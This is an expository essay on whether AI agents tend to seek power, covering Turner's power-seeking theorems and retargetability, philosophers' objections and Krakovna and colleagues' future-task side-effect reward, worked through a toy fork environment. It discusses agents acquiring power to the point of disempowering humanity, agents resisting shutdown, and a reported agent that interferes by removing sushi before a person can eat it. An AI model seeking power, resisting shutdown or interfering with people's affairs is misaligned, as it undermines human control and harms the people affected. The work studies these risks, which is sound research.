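The agent also has to give enough weight to future rewards. If rewards vary independently in all six states and $\gamma$ is close to 0, only the next state matters, so L and R are equally likely to be better. The share of reward functions for which going right is better rises from one half to three quarters as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

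A state with higher power is not always the better choice for most reward functions. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal explanation of the theorems, includes an environment that lacks the symmetry the theorems require. With one distribution of rewards, a state with no further choices is better than a state that leaves a choice open under about 91% of reward functions in that environment.

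The theorems also allow the agent to give up its options. After going right in the fork, an optimal agent immediately picks a door and is left with a single outcome. Turner compares this to earning money in order to spend it.

"Most" counts rearrangements regardless of how often each one occurs. Suppose the reward is in L in 70% of tasks and in each of the other end states in 10%. Shifting the 70% to A, B or C gives three other task distributions. If the agent learns its task only after moving left or right, three of the four distributions favour going right, as the theorem leads us to expect. But an agent trained on the original distribution should go left. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be likelier than others in practice.

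### Retargetable training

The theorems about optimal policies don't show what an imperfect agent would do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A process that makes a choice based on some settings, such as a reward function, is retargetable if changing those settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

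More precisely, suppose each setting that leads to L has $n$ rearrangements that lead to A, B or C, and no two settings share a rearrangement. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead right as lead left. For an agent that picks the end state with the highest reward, $n$ is 3. The result does not apply to an agent that always goes left, because that agent is not retargetable.

An agent that ignores rewards and picks an end state at random also meets the condition, since it goes right three quarters of the time under every setting, but it has no preference for R. In these theorems, a "tendency" to keep options open refers to how often an agent goes right across settings, so an agent can have this tendency without trying to keep its options open.

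Retargetability connects the theorems to exploration. Turner and Tadepalli discuss training an agent in Montezuma's Revenge with a reward for each type of item it holds at the end. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards can make it fetch something from elsewhere. Suppose a better explorer can reach three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If a key from the first room is worth more than the sword, the agent may stay, but swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable in general.

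If that is right, reward-free pretraining should make agents more retargetable, because it gives them more outcomes that a later reward can select. But the same flexibility makes a forward-backward agent turn left in the fork when the reward is in L.

### Turner's warnings

In May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of his informal explanation. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" and its picture of reward "cripplingly unrealistic". He said then that the work on retargetability treated reward functions more realistically, but in his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he described both papers as irrelevant counting arguments.

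One of his objections is that reward, in modern training methods, controls how strongly each experience changes the network's weights. A network trained this way may behave in ways that earned reward in training without having reward as its goal. A theorem about the best policy for a reward function therefore does not establish which policy will result from training with that reward.

We can't settle this by counting possible results either. The essay quotes an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope in which networks learn to add four-digit numbers, even though almost all functions that fit the training examples give wrong answers to other sums. A simple count would wrongly predict that the networks fail on new sums, because it ignores that training favours some functions over others.

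Training can also produce option-keeping that the optimal policy lacks. Suppose a network in the fork has learned to use the task's identity at R but not yet at the start. Going right then earns 3/4 and going left earns 1/4, so training pushes the network to the right. Once the network can use the task's identity at the start too, the L task should correct this habit. But if the reward is in L in only one task out of a thousand, always going right lowers the average reward by just 0.001, so the correction could be very slow. A task-conditioned agent might therefore acquire a lasting habit of going right, though this depends on the order in which the network learns things, which neither power-seeking theorem covers.

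Turner's 2024 essay mainly argues against the idea that language models would develop hidden goals after pretraining on text and light further training. A commenter asked about a model trained for a very long time on outcomes in many environments, until it pursues goals in a wide variety of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea: "you train for agency, you might well get ...". That case is much closer to multitask reward. But an agent that pursues whatever goal it has still goes left when the reward is in L.

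### What the philosophers dispute

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve many different goals from the claim that agents will pursue power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He mainly argues against the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, which requires a much stronger preference than ordinarily liking to keep options open.

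Tarsney (2025) gives a partial answer in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responding to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. If we know nothing about an agent's values, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. These preferences could therefore cancel out, leaving the usefulness of power as a reason to expect the agent to seek it. This answer is weaker for an agent trained on known tasks, because we can check whether those tasks ever reward it for holding on to power.

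Thorstad also objects to counting states. His example, adapted to the fork, replaces L with ten connected rooms that the agent can never leave. The agent could now settle in any of 13 places, and if each is equally likely to have the highest reward, going left is optimal 10 times out of 13. Thorstad calls his version Dreamland and suggests filling it with harmless internal activities such as counting sheep. If the counting argument is right, agents that might resist being shut down would willingly enter Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to remove. Thorstad thinks agents would probably treat the ten rooms as practically the same, in which case the number of states is a poor predictor of what they will do.

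The best response is to count tasks instead of states. The ten rooms are real alternatives only if some task distinguishes between them; otherwise they amount to one outcome. But then the conclusion depends on which tasks the agent faces, not just on the shape of the environment.

His last objection is that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about the agent. Suppose an agent values L most. It acts on the values it has, even though most rearrangements of them would send it right. The rearrangements also don't show that the agent could easily have had different values, since its training may have made the current ones very likely. Thorstad makes the same point about a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Listing more crimes the person could commit would increase the number of criminal rearrangements without making the person more likely to be a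 criminal.

This objection is weaker for multitask training, where the rearrangements occur as actual tasks. The agent practises all four tasks in the fork, which are rearrangements of one another. We can conclude that it will go right in three of the four, but we already knew that from the task-conditioned policy.

Gallow reaches a similar result by counting plans. If an agent has randomly chosen desires and commits to a plan in advance, it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. The fork has one plan that starts by going left and three that start by going right, so the agent is somewhat biased towards going right because more plans begin that way. The agent is also biased against plans that leave more to chance. For example, a coin toss between A and B can never be better than both.

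Tarsney tries to state the part of the argument that survives these objections. He measures power by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one situation offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. In the fork, an agent that could wait at the start without penalty would have everything R offers and L as well. This comparison does not apply to R and L, because an agent at R cannot reach L. They become comparable only if we treat relabelled outcomes as equivalent, and then the guarantee is only that the agent is at least as likely to go right as left.

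Gallow warns that it is easy to define power in a way that makes its usefulness trivially true. Tarsney replies that his results also have consequences for behaviour, since nearly any agent that maximises expected utility will accept a small enough risk to reach a situation that extends its possibilities in every direction.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2 and leave 1/6 for each of the others. Neither option gives more power in general, because the better one depends on the agent's goal. If the agent dislikes only one outcome, it should rule that outcome out, which makes it certain to be satisfied, compared with a probability of 5/6 under the second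 option. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second option, which gives it a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

The ranking is more useful at the extreme, because almost any agent would want to be able to bring about whatever outcome it likes. Tarsney therefore expects power to be a better predictor of behaviour if future AI systems have a real chance of near-total control than if they have many rivals.

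### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

A designer can also reward an agent directly for keeping options open. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) wanted agents to complete a task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They reasoned that the damage matters because someone may want the vase later, so they gave the agent an extra reward for being able to do an unknown second task, which starts where the first one ended.

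If the first task ends in state $s$, the extra reward in a deterministic environment is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta \sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{N_i(s)}.$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is to reach state $i$, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps needed to get there, and $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks. A goal the agent can no longer reach adds nothing.

Suppose the first task in the fork ends when the agent reaches L or R, and the next goal is equally likely to be any of the six states. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$. In L, only L is still reachable, so the extra reward is 1/6, or about 0.17. In R, it is $(1 + 3 \times 0.9)/6$, or about 0.62. If both states complete the first task, the agent goes right. If only L completes it, for a reward of 1, the agent abandons the task once $\beta$ exceeds about 2.2. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the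 largest $\beta$ that still let the agent do its current task.

The extra reward also creates an incentive to interfere. In one of their environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. The agent takes the sushi off the belt, because once it is eaten the agent can never do a task that involves it. The agent can have the same incentive whenever an option would disappear without its intervention. In a simple case with two states, the agent can let the first state change permanently into the second or prevent the change. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent prevents it unless the second state is at least ten times as likely to be the next goal.

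To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary copy that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. The agent gets credit for a future task only if the copy could also do it, and if the copy would take longer, the agent gets only as much credit as the copy would. Since the person eats the sushi by default, the agent gets no credit for saving it. They prove that in deterministic environments this removes the incentive to interfere. The designer still has to choose the default, which can be difficult when "doing nothing" has no clear meaning.

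The table shows the average number of unwanted effects per episode in small grid worlds. In the box task, the agent has to move a box out of the way and can avoid pushing it into a corner. In the last two tasks, it collects two or three coins without trapping the boxes around them. The learned versions estimate the value of future tasks with a neural network.

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
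|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with default, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with default, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

A reward for being able to return to the start works only if the task requires no irreversible actions. For example, collecting a coin already makes the starting state unreachable, so the agent loses no further reward by trapping boxes. The future-task reward still distinguishes between collecting only the coin and collecting it while trapping a box.

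These agents kept options open because Krakovna and colleagues added a reward for doing so. But ordinary training could create a similar incentive. If an agent did two tasks in a row without a reset, and training credited its early actions with reward from the second task, then breaking the vase would sometimes reduce its task reward. Multitask reward should then favour keeping options open without a bonus, for the same reason that an agent in the fork should go right if it learns its task late. The experiment does not test this, because the agent's future tasks are hypothetical.

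### From the pretraining evidence to the claim

The experiments on reward-free pretraining were not designed to test whether ordinary task reward produces option-keeping. Most of them rewarded agents for reach, so they are poor evidence about agents that receive no such reward. A defender of the idea could reply that the added reward only speeds up something task reward would eventually favour. LaMer gives this reply some support, because its agents appear to have learned to gather information from task reward alone. But gathering information is different from keeping options open, which only empowerment rewards among the main families of intrinsic reward.

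Resets are the next obstacle. They restore any options the agent has lost, so an agent trained with them has had no occasion to learn to protect its options. The best reply is that this makes the benchmarks a harsh test, because an agent deployed in the real world gets few resets and would have more reason to be careful there. That is a good argument that a deployed agent ought to be careful, and Krakovna and colleagues' experiments show that a suitable reward can teach it to be, but the argument doesn't show that an agent trained with resets will have learned this.

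The test tasks also give an agent few options that it could permanently lose. Many of them reward a robot for walking, running or reaching places, and the robot can usually go back to where it was. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, their power differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01, so preferring the more powerful state would make almost no difference to how an agent behaves. Craftax is a partial exception, because pretraining also helped with collecting materials and making tools there, but its scores do not show whether the agent saves anything for later. Montezuma's Revenge comes closer to testing this, and the RND agent rarely saved the keys it would need.

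Finally, the benchmarks measure ability rather than preference, but ability still matters for keeping options open. Suppose an agent in the fork learns its task after its first move but can reach only $k$ of the three states A, B and C on request. Going right then earns it $k/4$, which is no better than going left when $k = 1$ and three times as good when $k = 3$. Broad pretraining can therefore give an agent a reason to keep its options open.

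The agent still has to act on that reason, and researchers could test whether it does by subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever it goes right. An agent that has all three skills and learns its task late should accept a penalty of up to 0.5. Accepting a larger one would suggest a preference for open options that its tasks do not justify.
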